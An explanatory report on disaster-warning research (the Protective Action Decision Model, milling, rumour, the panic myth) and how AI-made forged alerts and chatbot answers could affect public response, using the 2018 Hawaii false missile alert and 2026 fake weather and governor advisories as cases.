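# How AI-generated content could change public coordination during fast-moving catastrophes

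## What disaster research found about warnings, rumours and public response

In a sudden disaster, such as a wildfire, a flash flood, a chemical leak or an armed attack, the people nearby have minutes or hours to decide whether to leave, take shelter, help someone else or stay where they are. Disaster researchers use the term "protective action" for anything people do to avoid harm, such as boiling tap water after a contamination notice or driving out of a burning valley. Few people decide alone. They watch their neighbours, ring relatives, turn on the radio and search their phones, and their decisions depend a good deal on what they think other people know and are about to do. Public coordination consists of these warnings, questions, reports and mutual observation, and the pattern of action that results.

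Research on how the public responds to disasters is decades older than generative AI. It began in the United States in the late 1940s, when federal agencies wanted to know whether the population would panic under nuclear attack, as *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) recounts. Over several decades of floods, hurricanes and industrial accidents, researchers developed a fairly detailed picture of how people get from a warning to an action. Their findings help identify where that process could be affected by synthetic media (images, video, audio or text that somebody has made or altered with AI) and by AI assistants (chatbots, voice assistants and AI search summaries that answer people's questions).

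### One household, one warning

The standard account of that path is the Protective Action Decision Model, which Lindell and Perry (2012) describe as a series of stages. At most stages, the person at risk has to answer a question before going on to the next.

Suppose a woman is at home with two children on the edge of a hill town, on a dry September evening. Her husband is at work with the family's only car. At 6:40 she gets an alert on her phone to evacuate because of a wildfire.

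Smoke over a ridge is an environmental cue, something people see, smell or hear for themselves. Neighbours packing their car are a social cue. An alert is a warning, a message that somebody sends through some channel to a receiver. Any of these can start people deciding how to respond, but some are much clearer than others. A tornado's funnel cloud leaves little doubt, while the sea drawing back before a tsunami is easy to misread. People can't see, smell or hear radiation and some toxic chemicals, so they depend entirely on what others tell them.

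Before the woman can weigh anything, the alert has to reach her, and she has to pay attention to it and understand it. Lindell and Perry treat these steps as largely automatic, which may be why planners overlook them. In Saragosa, Texas, tornado warnings went out over an English-language radio station and missed residents who listened to Spanish-language stations. The wording of alerts can also be confusing. Kuligowski, Waugh and colleagues (2023), in *Ember Alerts*, found that American wildfire alerts used inconsistent terms to trigger evacuation, both within and between states, so a family that has moved house may not know whether a phrase means "leave" or "pack".

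The woman then makes three sets of judgements. She judges the threat mainly by what it could do to her own household: injury or death, a burnt house, lost days of work and school. She judges the possible actions by whether they would protect her and how much money, time, effort and cooperation from other people they would require. She judges the people involved, including the sheriff who sent the alert, the local television station and her neighbours, by how much they know, how far she trusts them and whether she thinks it is their job to protect her.

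After making those judgements, she asks whether the threat is real, whether she needs to do anything about it, what she could do, which option is best, and whether she has to act now. The last question causes a lot of trouble. Leaving is disruptive, so people in the path of a hurricane often wait until the last minute, then run into bad weather and traffic they could have avoided by leaving earlier. Even a family that has firmly decided to leave may not go. The car may be across town, and Lindell and Perry report that separated families are unlikely to evacuate until they have reunited or at least agreed on a place to meet.

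Whenever she cannot answer one of the questions with a clear yes or no, she looks for more information and goes back through the earlier stages with what she finds. If the warning is vague, she can keep repeating this until it is too late to leave.

Lindell and Perry do not expect everyone to go through every step of their model. An extremely credible or powerful source may get people to move at once without explanation. They also concede that it is still not entirely clear what motivates people to protect themselves, and that parts of the model rest on conflicting findings or almost none. Researchers have had more success in predicting whether households leave than when, which is a weakness for fast disasters, where the main question is when. Lindell and Perry knew of no research on how long people take to decide, as distinct from how long they take to pack. *From perception to action in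 public health emergencies* points out that the model is deliberately general about how people seek, avoid and verify information, a gap that bears directly on AI.

### Milling, and why people want a second source

Researchers use the term "milling" for the time people spend seeking confirmation and talking to others between receiving a warning and acting on it. Sutton's *Lessons on rumoring, style, and consistency from a haz-mat message* traces the term to the sociologists Turner and Killian, who pictured a group milling about while its members work out together what the situation calls for. Dennis Mileti later applied it to warnings.

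People normally check a warning before they act on it. Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies for the US government and concluded that most people do not take protective action on the first warning they hear. They turn on the radio or television, and they call friends and relatives to ask what they think and what they plan to do. These calls are the main reason telephone lines clog after an alert. Lindell and Perry add that people typically check with a different source through a different channel. For example, a woman who receives a fire alert calls her sister or looks for the fire on the news.

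People look for a second source partly because abandoning a house for the night is a large step to take on the strength of a few words. A second source that agrees with the first makes a mistake less likely, provided the two are independent. Mileti and Sorensen stress that rare and unfamiliar dangers also leave people with far more questions than a warning answers. This creates an information vacuum, a period in which the public's demand for facts exceeds what trusted sources have released. People are eager for detail during this period, and Mileti and Sorensen found that officials almost never give them too much.

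Milling, the searching and confirming people do before they act on a warning, helps them understand the warning, believe it and see that it applies to them. People who succeed in confirming a warning may also be more likely to follow its advice. But milling uses up the time they have to act, so there is a good practical case for warnings that answer people's questions in advance. In *Milling and Public Warnings* (2018), Wood, Mileti and colleagues tested mobile alerts with varying amounts of information and found that longer messages left people less inclined to search and confirm before acting. The study measured only what participants expected to do, and people in real danger may behave differently. Still, the result counts against keeping warnings short as if they were advertisements, a habit Mileti and Sorensen had complained of in 1990. They wrote that a short warning sends people on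 an "information scavenger hunt" among friends, neighbours and superstitions.

### What a complete warning contains

Mileti and Sorensen's review produced a list of five contents that emergency managers still use. The examples here are theirs, slightly shortened.

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who is giving the warning, preferably several people or bodies together | The mayor, the head of civil defence, university scientists, the weather service and the Red Cross |
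| Hazard | What is coming and how it can hurt people | A wall of water 20 feet high, moving at 40 miles per hour |
| Place | Which areas are in danger, and which are not | Between Second and Fifth Streets, from Elm Avenue to Magnolia Boulevard |
| Time | How long people have | No tsunami before 10 p.m.; be north of the highway by 9:45 |
| Guidance | What to do, in terms that fit the place | Go to ground higher than the top of City Hall |

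The parts of a warning support one another. People rarely follow an instruction without a reason, and a description of the hazard gives them one. If they know the danger is in the air, they can see why they should close the windows. "Wildfire, evacuate" gives the woman the hazard and only part of the guidance. She still has to find out who sent the message, whether her street is in the area, how long she has and where to go, and each question is a reason to pick up the phone.

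Her alert is fairly typical. In the United States, officials can send Wireless Emergency Alerts, text messages of up to 90 or 360 characters, to mobile phones in an area. In *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023) coded 6,080 of them from 2012 to 2022 and found that only 8.5 per cent contained all five parts. Authorities most often left out the source and the time. Limited space was part of the problem. Olson's slide presentation of the same title reports that 69.2 per cent of the messages were of the 90-character kind, which the study found less likely to be complete. According to the slides, the count excluded, among other things, missing-person alerts, updates, messages in Spanish and everything from the National Weather Service, so the 8.5 per cent figure does not cover tornado warnings, for example.

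It is not settled whether all five parts of a message matter equally. Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, found that people who read a complete message in a standard format understood and believed it better, and felt more able to act, than people who read the kind of alert that authorities now send, even when that alert was complete. Order and wording evidently matter as well as contents. In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2026) removed one part at a time from complete messages about a wildfire and a chemical release. The effects depended on both the missing part and the hazard. This seems right, since most people have some idea what to do about a fire but hardly any idea what to do about a cloud of chlorine.

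### Panic, and the fear of it

Officials hold back information partly because they fear that false alarms will lead people to ignore later warnings, although Mileti and Sorensen found that the public tolerates false alarms when someone explains them. Officials worry more about panic, but early studies found less of it than the agencies that funded them had expected.

Tierney and colleagues write that by the 1960s, the evidence showed that panic was not a problem in disasters. Residents did much of the search and rescue themselves, supported one another, set aside old local conflicts for a while, and committed fewer deviant acts than in normal times. E. L. Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, pioneers of the field, presented these findings to general readers in *Psychology Today* in 1972. Researchers call the belief that the public panics in an emergency the panic myth. It has persisted despite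 the evidence. In 2005, the American Red Cross ran a preparedness campaign on the theme that nobody can stop a tornado or a terrorist attack, but "I can stop panic".

Panic does happen, under conditions that Mileti and Sorensen list: a closed space, an immediate and clear threat of death, and escape routes that will not let everyone out in time. A fire in a packed nightclub could meet these conditions, but a county under a flood warning does not.

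Some of the disagreement is about what "panic" means. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) opens with a construction worker who came down from the 34th floor of the World Trade Center's North Tower and described the stairwell as "a mass panic". Under the dictionary definition that Clarke cites, panic requires excessive alarm and injudicious efforts to escape, so hurrying down the stairs of a burning tower does not qualify. Officials also mistake the evacuation shadow for panic. This is researchers' term for people outside the danger zone who leave anyway because they are cautious or do not quite trust the warning. Researchers first documented it after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and saw it again before Hurricane Rita in 2005. Each of these drivers has sensible reasons to leave, but together they can fill the roads that people nearer the danger need, so an evacuation can go badly even when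 nobody panics.

The evidence has limits. Clarke (2003), in *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events*, calls panic "quite rare at least in the United States", and the qualification matters because so much of the fieldwork comes from there. Tierney and colleagues also distinguish disasters from riots, in which looting breaks out. An attack followed by false stories about who did it falls somewhere between the two, so findings from hurricanes may not apply to it.

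Lindell and Perry's explanation of bad decisions probably does carry over. They argue that when people respond inappropriately to a disaster, the cause is more often inadequate information than defective thinking. If they are right, anything that degrades the information people rely on can lead them to respond badly, even if they reason well.

The same goes for leaders, whose errors can affect far more lives. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) examines leaders who fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. Elite panic, as the idea is now known, is an exaggerated fear of public disorder that makes officials or leaders withhold facts or misdirect resources. Clarke and Chess draw on many examples, including the anthrax attacks of 2001, and call their argument "evocative, not definitive". The examples make the pattern plausible but do not show how often it occurs.

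Mileti and Sorensen report that emergency managers have withheld public warnings because they feared panic, though that fear rarely proved valid. Tierney and colleagues add that officials who expect looting send police to places where victims need direct help instead.

Tierney and colleagues' main case is Hurricane Katrina in 2005. News organisations that could barely check what was happening in New Orleans described its stranded residents as looters and violent criminals, then compared the city to a war zone. In one widely circulated set of photographs, the captions described black residents as "looting" goods and white residents as "finding" them. Much of the reporting came from rumour and later proved inaccurate, but by then it had influenced officials to adopt strategies that Tierney and colleagues consider unproductive and outright harmful. Their evidence is preliminary, a selection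 of examples from three newspapers over two weeks, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knew for certain what had happened in the city. Even so, the case shows that false reports can do damage even when the public doesn't believe them, if the people who command the police and the army do.

### Two accounts of rumour

A rumour is an unconfirmed account, true or false, that people pass on while trying to make sense of an unclear situation. Sutton gives an example from Oklahoma, where officials sent a phone alert about a wildfire near the town of Jennings. The alert mentioned hazardous materials but not which ones. The fire was close to a marijuana farm, and Sutton and a colleague guessed, not very seriously, that the danger was a contact high. In the text, the word EMERGENCY also ran straight into the 3 that began a distance in miles, and someone on X announced a "level 3 hazardous materials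 emergency". Few people saw the post. Readers were filling in what the official message had left unclear, and nobody involved was lying or even careless by ordinary standards.

In 1946 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed a rule for when this happens. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015) quotes the original wording: the amount of rumour varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned "times the ambiguity of the evidence". In symbols,

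R ∝ i × a

where R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i the importance and a the ambiguity. The multiplication sign does the work. With addition, a matter of great importance would breed rumours even when the facts were plain. With multiplication, either factor at zero brings the whole to zero. Importance and ambiguity have no agreed units, so the "basic law of rumor" is closer to a rule of thumb than to a law. As practical advice it is clear enough, though. Officials cannot make a wildfire unimportant to the people living next to it, and that leaves them the ambiguity to work on.

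The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani argued in 1966 that people who pass on a rumour are solving a problem together. When official information is late or missing, informal communication surges, and people pool what little they know into the best explanation they can find. On this account rumour resembles milling, and Sutton treats the two as closely related.

The two accounts agree on a lot, including the value of prompt facts, but they define rumour differently. Allport and Postman thought of it as a claim that passes from person to person without standards of evidence, which makes it a defective message and suggests that the remedy is a correction. Shibutani saw it as a working hypothesis that may be the best available, especially where officials have a motive to conceal something. On his account, the remedy is to answer the question people were trying to answer, because someone told only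 that a rumour is false still does not know whether to leave.

*Rumors Have Rules* (Spiro and Starbird, 2023) retells a case that fits both accounts. In the spring of 1954, while the United States was testing nuclear bombs in the Pacific, residents of Bellingham, Washington, noticed pits in their car windscreens and suspected vandals. People in nearby towns checked their own cars and found pits too, and the theories grew to include sand fleas, cosmic rays and nuclear fallout. Within a week the reports had reached Seattle, 90 miles away. The matter was important to residents and the evidence was unclear, as Allport and Postman's rule requires. Residents were also running a kind of amateur investigation, in which they inspected cars, compared findings and proposed competing explanations. The pits were real, but drivers had never looked at their windscreens so closely before. The rumour collapsed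 after scientists and local authorities refuted the main theories. Spiro and Starbird attribute this to the public's trust in those authorities, though they are cautious about the old reports.

### What changed when rumours moved online

Social media gave researchers a minute-by-minute written record of people working out a rumour, which Shibutani never had. For *Could This Be True?*, Starbird, Spiro and colleagues (2016) collected about 10.6 million tweets after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 and 5.4 million after the siege of a Sydney café in 2014, and followed three rumours from each. They coded every distinct tweet about these rumours for whether it affirmed or denied the story and whether it expressed doubt. Consistent with older accounts, much of the doubt looked like milling in written form: open questions, theories, challenges to a source and hopes that the story was untrue.

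The proportions are less reassuring for people who go online to confirm a warning. In five of the six rumours, between 71 and 97 per cent of the posts affirmed the story. In the sixth, about the Sydney suburb of Lakemba, 61 per cent of the posts denied it. The share of posts expressing uncertainty ranged from 43 per cent, for claims that the Boston bombing was a staged "false flag" attack, down to 2 per cent, for a story that a man had been about to propose to his girlfriend at the finish line. Most posts about each rumour therefore expressed no doubt. However, most people who post about a bombing are presumably in no danger from it, so the figures describe what a threatened person would find online rather than how that person would behave.

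Spiro and Starbird think several factors should be added to the older theory. Online rumours spread further when people can contribute a photograph or a theory of their own, and when they reach an account with a large audience. People with something to gain can plant rumours and manipulate recommendation systems. First-hand accounts, photographs and video make a rumour more compelling, and repetition makes it more believable, an effect psychologists identified in the 1970s. Spiro and Starbird built their framework for American elections and had presented it to only a few officials when they wrote. They expect it to work for disasters too, but have not yet demonstrated this.

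In *What is going on?*, Starbird, Prochaska and Yamron later examined 479 tweets from a collection of 1.8 million about the 2022 election in Arizona. They concluded that misleading rumours often combine accurate evidence with a faulty frame, the story people use to interpret the evidence. The windscreen rumour followed a similar pattern. Elections are slower and more partisan than floods, so the finding may not apply to disasters. If it does, even reliable detection of fake images will miss a good share of the misleading material, because the pictures in it are real.

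Online rumours also reach news media and emergency services. After an earthquake in Chile, rumours spread on Twitter of an active volcano and a tsunami warning in Valparaíso. *Microblog Analysis as a Programme of Work* (2015) cites that case, along with research on crises in which news media or emergency services picked up unverified statements and so gave them credibility. A household that checks a rumour with an official source may then hear the same unverified claim.

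### Where AI-generated content can enter

Most of this research is older than generative AI and cannot show how much difference AI makes, but it does narrow the likely places for a change to four.

A forger who copies an official alert exploits the kind of credibility that, according to Lindell and Perry, can make people act without asking further questions. The forger can also use a language model to include all five parts of a complete warning, in several languages, so people can't assume that a well-made message is genuine. Officials could use the same tools to improve their own alerts, since fewer than one in ten is complete.

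**The search for confirmation**

A woman who hears of a wildfire can now ask a chatbot whether it is near her street. A correct answer might spare her a long round of phone calls. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that there is no danger or no warning, she might stop checking when she most needs to continue. Fabricated video can also mislead her. It is strictly a message from some source, but people may treat it as an environmental cue, as though they had seen the flames themselves. The distinction was already blurring before this, since *How IoT Enables the Protective Action Decision Model* counts air-quality sensor readings as environmental cues, though they too arrive on a screen. If her chatbot and her sister both rely on the same false post, she has one source but thinks she has two. These problems should matter more for hazards that people cannot see, such as radiation, than for those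 they can.

Dispatchers, engineers and police commanders get much of their information about what has happened and where from the public. A fake photograph of a collapsed bridge can send a crew to the wrong place even if no resident acts on it. Fake scenes of looting would reach officials who, if the research on elite panic is right, are already inclined to believe them.

How people respond to a warning can depend on what they expect others to do. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A siren in a town square comes close to creating common knowledge because people hear it and see one another hearing it, whereas people who receive the same private message can't tell who else got it. This difference matters little for many protective actions, such as leaving a house in the path of a fire, which is worth doing whatever the neighbours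 do. It matters more when an action works only if others join in, such as sandbagging a whole riverbank or keeping a road clear for the streets nearest the fire, and for people who leave only after seeing enough others leave. Synthetic media can change these expectations without convincing anybody. Someone who can tell that a video of cars streaming out of town is fake may still think the neighbours will believe it, and leave at once to get ahead of them.

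## False official warnings, from Hawaii in 2018 to forged alerts in 2026

Authorities can send a false warning through the official system. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent an alert to mobile phones, televisions and radios across the state. It read, "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." There was no missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to say so over the same system. The alert involved no forgery or generative AI, so it is a useful baseline for judging forged warnings. It shows how people respond to a terrifying message that does come from the government.

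### Thirty-eight minutes

The false alert began with an unannounced missile drill, according to the minute-by-minute account of the morning that Wiley (2018) gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of phone and broadcast networks, in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*. The night supervisor had decided to run the drill just as the day shift came on. The day supervisor thought it was for the outgoing crew, so nobody was overseeing the officers who received it. At 8:05 the night supervisor called them, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script for a live alert and included the sentence "this is not a drill".

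The other officers in the room understood that this was an exercise. The officer at the terminal later wrote that they had heard "this is not a drill" and missed the rest. That officer picked the live alert from a menu that mixed live and test messages, then clicked "yes" on a confirmation prompt that was the same for both. No second person had to approve the message. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so its investigators could not judge how credible this account was.

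| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, and the room learns that the alert is live |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
| 8:24 | The governor, who had not known his Twitter password, shares the post |
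| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction through the alert system |
| 8:30 | The agency rings the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, television and radio |

The agency knew of its error within about two minutes. The cancellation at 8:12 stopped equipment from passing the alert on, but it didn't send an all-clear or remove the original message from people's screens. Staff had never planned for a false alert and had no correction ready to send. They phoned county officials and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed the agency's lines.

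*The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018) attributes the delay in correcting the alert to local officials' belief that they needed federal approval. Wiley's timeline only partly supports this. Once the agency reached FEMA, they settled the matter in 45 seconds, but staff didn't meet to discuss a correction until 20 minutes after the alert, and writing and sending it took another 14 minutes.

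Gissing and Avci estimate that a real missile would have struck 12 to 15 minutes after the alert. The first official denial came after 13 minutes, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Researchers surveying public on social media use during false missile alert* reports that Tulsi Gabbard, who represented Hawaii in Congress, had tweeted by 8:19 that the alarm was false. So for nearly all the time in which a decision could have mattered, people had only the alert and whatever they could find out for themselves.

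### What people did

The message had only some of Mileti and Sorensen's five parts of a complete warning. It identified a hazard and a place but gave no source or time, and its guidance did not explain what would count as shelter from a ballistic missile. The older research would predict a good deal of milling before anyone acted.

It is hard to say how many people looked for more information before acting, because the findings of the two main studies differ. Gissing and Avci gathered media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning. Of these, 136 described some protective action, and they estimate that 64 may have made no attempt to confirm the alert. DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) surveyed volunteers in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*. Most of the volunteers looked for more information before taking shelter, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*.

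Neither group is a representative sample of people in Hawaii. Reporters tend to quote people with a dramatic story, and DeYoung and colleagues recruited through social media and email, which probably favoured people who had gone online to check. The studies' counting methods also differ. Gissing and Avci's 136 include people who phoned or texted others to warn them or to say how they felt, and some of those calls look a lot like milling.

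Among the people who said in interviews that they had checked the alert, 26 mentioned social media, 16 searched websites, 16 listened for sirens, 15 contacted other people, 11 turned on the television and only three called the authorities. Four people decided the alert was false because they heard no sirens. But at least one person tweeted that sirens were going off in Hawaii, so someone who looked on Twitter for reports of sirens could have concluded that the alert was real.

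That tweet comes from a collection made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). For *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, Murthy, Krishna and colleagues coded 14,530 original tweets from the collection, 5,880 from the 38 minutes before the correction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, expressed fear and asked whether it was real. One asked where the news coverage was. After the correction, three new themes appeared: anger at the agency that sent the alert, mistrust of future alerts, and dismay at not having known how to shelter. Murthy and colleagues do not report how common each theme was, and they selected tweets by keyword, so some of the writers may have been far from Hawaii.

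Jennifer Trivedi of the University of Delaware, who arrived in Hawaii two days later to interview residents and tourists, also found that people had been confused about where to go and whether to fetch their children. She told UDaily's *False-alarm lessons* that almost nobody used the word "panic". In Gissing and Avci's interviews, 21 people did describe themselves as panicked, but most of what they and others did was fairly orderly, such as going indoors, often into the bathroom, and calling their families.

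The correction did not immediately calm everyone. Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver studied 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people who probably lived in Hawaii. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* reports that expressed anxiety rose by 3.4 per cent every 15 minutes until the all-clear, and that some people's anxiety stayed high for at least two days. Some people did not know whether to believe the corrective tweets. Their doubt seems reasonable, because the alert had come through the state's own warning system and the denial came through Twitter.

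### Whether people stop listening

DeYoung told the University of Georgia that people generally do not disregard warnings that come after a false alarm, despite officials' fear of "crying wolf." Her respondents did say they would trust a future tsunami warning more than a future missile warning. If they meant it, the false alarm mostly damaged trust in missile warnings.

The closest evidence on how false warnings affect behaviour comes from American tornado warnings, which are wrong often enough to study. The national false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, is about three in four.

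Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of the event how they had responded to an actual warning. People were less likely to have taken protective action in counties where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false alarms. Each extra percentage point in that share was associated with about 2 per cent lower odds of acting, after controlling for factors such as having children at home or a family emergency plan.

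People did not seem to notice the false alarms. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict these ratings. Nor did the ratings predict what people did. Unlike the villagers in the fable, who stay at home because they have learned that the boy lies, people in counties with higher ratios acted less without believing that they had been misled more. They may learn from experience without keeping count, or something else about those counties may explain the pattern. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" and note that most earlier work on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no cry-wolf effect.

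Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and reached a different conclusion. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they reported taking action. People who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to say they had acted, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

Differences between the surveys could explain the conflict. Trainor and colleagues asked about a specific recent event, while Lim and colleagues relied on longer memories and worked in a region where the false-alarm ratio is high nearly everywhere. The ratio averaged about 87 per cent in their participants' counties, and roughly 30 per cent of participants lived where no observed tornado had followed any warning in five years. Any effect of the ratio is harder to detect with few low-ratio places for comparison. The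 UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) leans towards the view that frequent false alarms weaken responses over time, and recommends that agencies be open to keep trust.

Lim and colleagues also asked people how they would react after a false alarm. About 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 55 per cent said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Some people must have said both. These people would still take a warning seriously but would take longer to act on it. In Carnation, Washington, where a dam siren has gone off falsely many times, a resident similarly told Nautilus that she would feel the rush of panic, then wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real.

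All of this concerns honest errors. Respondents in Trainor and colleagues' study distinguished warnings that were justified at the time from warnings that never had any basis, and a few described false alarms as lies. A forged warning is plainly a lie, and we cannot tell from tornado research how people would respond after several of them.

### Forged warnings

The forgeries of 2026 are less dramatic than a missile alert. In September, Lead Stories' *Storm Of Made-Up Severe Weather Posts Floods Timelines* (2026) described a run of AI-made "severe weather alerts" on Facebook, many of them still images and maps. Each showed one state under a lurid radar picture, with a caption that listed its main cities and warned of floods, fallen trees and power cuts. Only the place names in the text changed from post to post. One map appeared to show a hurricane over Indiana, which is hundreds of miles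 from the sea.

Some of the posts gave sensible advice, such as to charge devices and stay off flooded roads. None gave a date, so they seemed urgent for as long as people shared them. A missing time is a useful clue that an alert is fake, but not proof, because Olson and colleagues found that American authorities often leave the time out of their own alerts. Lead Stories thinks the posts were meant to go viral, and does not report that anyone took shelter. The posts may do more harm by surrounding real forecasts with false warnings than by sending people to shelter needlessly.

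SuperTalk Mississippi's *Mississippi DPS warns of AI-generated fake public safety advisory* (2026) reported that in early December the state's Department of Public Safety warned of an AI-generated advisory in the name of the governor, Tate Reeves. The fake advisory announced restrictions on trail rides, bonfires and other large outdoor events. It carried state seals, a fabricated signature and a QR code, according to the Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media* (2026). The department told people not to scan the code and asked them to verify announcements through official state channels.

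During the Covid-19 pandemic, somebody circulated a forged letter in Reeves' name announcing the end of the state's mask mandate. The Jackson Free Press' *Mississippi* reported the emergency agency's reply: "The letter is a FAKE". A competent forger with a scanned letterhead could make such a letter without AI. The weather posts suggest that generative AI adds volume, because one person can make a version for every state in an afternoon.

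The weather posts and the two letters reached people who had more than a few minutes to decide. For people with only minutes, there is so far a thought experiment. In *Exploring epistemic security* (December 2022), Seger asked readers to imagine an emergency text message warning of a high risk of a nuclear strike on the nearest big city. The warning is plausible because nuclear powers have been quarrelling for months. People on social media seem terrified, but many of the accounts may be bots. The reader's first thought is that the message could well be fake, and there is no real way of knowing.

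Seger uses the scenario to argue for epistemic security, a society's ability to keep producing, sharing and recognising reliable information under pressure. Comparing it with Hawaii shows how much people's belief in an alert depends on what they already suspect. In Gissing and Avci's interviews, 36 people said they had believed the alert because of the tension between the United States and North Korea, and only two took it for a joke or hoax. In Seger's scenario, the same tension would make a real strike more likely and give a forger a good reason to send a false alert then.

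### What a message can prove about itself

Seger's "SMS emergency message" could mean two different things. One is an official alert like Hawaii's, which starts with an officer logging in to alerting software with official credentials. The software passes the message to FEMA's Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, a gateway that sends it to phone companies and broadcasters. An outsider cannot simply post to that system. Its security depends on who holds the credentials and how carefully they use them. After 2018, Hawaii began to require two officers to sign in and approve every alert and test.

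Ordinary text messages, letters on Facebook and screenshots of alerts don't go through the gateway. People under stress can't be expected to tell these from official alerts. Gissing and Avci and the University of Georgia all call the Hawaii alert a "text message", although it went out through the official system. Many people also receive warnings secondhand, without the official tone or the locked-down channel. In the interviews, 17 people had heard from someone else, such as a relative.

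A copied message or image could in principle carry its provenance, a checkable record of where it came from and how it was altered. A cryptographic signature can show that the holder of a particular key issued a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is true. Hawaii's false alert would have passed any such check, because the agency did send it.

Automated systems can also mistake official tests for real warnings. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, collected official American weather alerts to evaluate an AI assistant, and found that all ten tsunami warnings in an early version of the dataset were tests, although each came from an authentic source. The assistant's software did not filter out tests, so it could have presented one to a user as an emergency.

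Watermarks are hidden signals that an AI company builds into its model's output, and they only help a detector tell which model made it. Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that people misuse them as a sign of falsehood. A genuine flood warning would be labeled if an agency drafted it with AI, but a forged one would go unlabeled if the forger's tool added no watermark. People can also remove watermarks, or add them to authentic material to discredit it. Once labels are common, readers may start to trust whatever has none. Germani and Spitale are mainly concerned with authorship, but the objection is stronger for emergencies because residents need to know who sent a warning and have little use for knowing which software helped make it.

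### When a doubtful warning is still worth acting on

If people often can't tell a genuine message from a forged one, it matters how much forgery a warning system can stand. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that for every 9 genuine warnings there is 1 forgery, that the two look identical, and that every genuine warning is correct. The chance that a given message is real is the number of genuine messages divided by the total:

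9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90 per cent

Now let the forgers produce ten times as many:

9 ÷ (9 + 10) = 47 per cent

Although a warning is now more likely to be fake than real, acting on it can still be worthwhile, because the decision also depends on how much trouble acting takes and how much harm it could prevent. Suppose that going into an inner room takes 1 unit of trouble and prevents 20 units of harm if the danger is real. If *p* is the chance that the message is real, going is worthwhile whenever 20 × *p* is more than 1, or *p* is above 5 per cent. The chance here is 47 per cent, well above that threshold. Going would stop being worthwhile only if there were at least 19 forgeries for every genuine warning.

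Suppose instead that the action costs 10 and still saves 20. It pays only above 50 per cent.

| Forgeries per 9 genuine warnings | Chance that a message is real | Action that costs 1 | Action that costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Worth taking | Worth taking |
| 10 | 47% | Worth taking | Not worth taking |
| 171 | 5% | Breaks even | Not worth taking |

Genuine warnings are not always correct. If the danger follows only one in four, as with tornado warnings, the 47 per cent drops to about 12, which is still high enough to make going to the inner room worthwhile.

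The calculation is different for a forged all-clear. Somebody already in the inner room saves perhaps 1 unit by coming out early and risks 20 if the danger is still there, so they should stay until they are more than 95 per cent sure the danger has passed. An all-clear that is 90 per cent likely to be genuine isn't enough. By this arithmetic, the message that ends an emergency needs better authentication than the one that starts it. In Hawaii the opposite happened, with the alert sent on the official system and the first denials posted on Twitter.

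People can also check a warning before acting on it or ignoring it, and forgery probably does most of its harm by encouraging them to do so. Checking saves effort if the message is fake but reduces protection if it is real. In the 47 per cent case with the low-effort action, even a check that settled the question for certain would be worthwhile only if the delay lost less than about 1.1 of the 20 units of protection, or 6 per cent. When a missile is 12 minutes away, a few minutes of scrolling could easily lose more than that, so it is better to take shelter first and check from there.

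Most of DeYoung and colleagues' respondents tried to verify the Hawaii alert before taking protective action, at a time when forged alerts were hardly a concern. Someone who knows about forgeries must also consider whether the alert is fake, and may well check on social media, where the forgeries circulate. Official advice can add to the delay. Mississippi's request to verify announcements through state channels is sound for a letter about bonfires, but people who called the state agency in Hawaii found the lines jammed. A population that had learned to verify everything could lose more lives by responding late to one real warning than by believing several fake ones. This is plausible, though nobody has measured it.

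Forgeries more easily deter people from actions that are risky, disruptive or expensive, because people often have good reason to hesitate before taking them. A hospital that moves its intensive-care patients puts some of them at risk even if the flood comes. A chemical plant may need days to restart after an emergency shutdown, and a family without a car may have to spend money it does not have to leave town. It makes sense to check before acting on such warnings, and enough forgeries can make it sensible to refuse until someone confirms the warning. People also face the same risks and losses each time they obey a forgery. A household can go to the inner room for all 19 warnings, 10 of them fake, but a hospital that evacuated every time would soon have no staff willing to do it.

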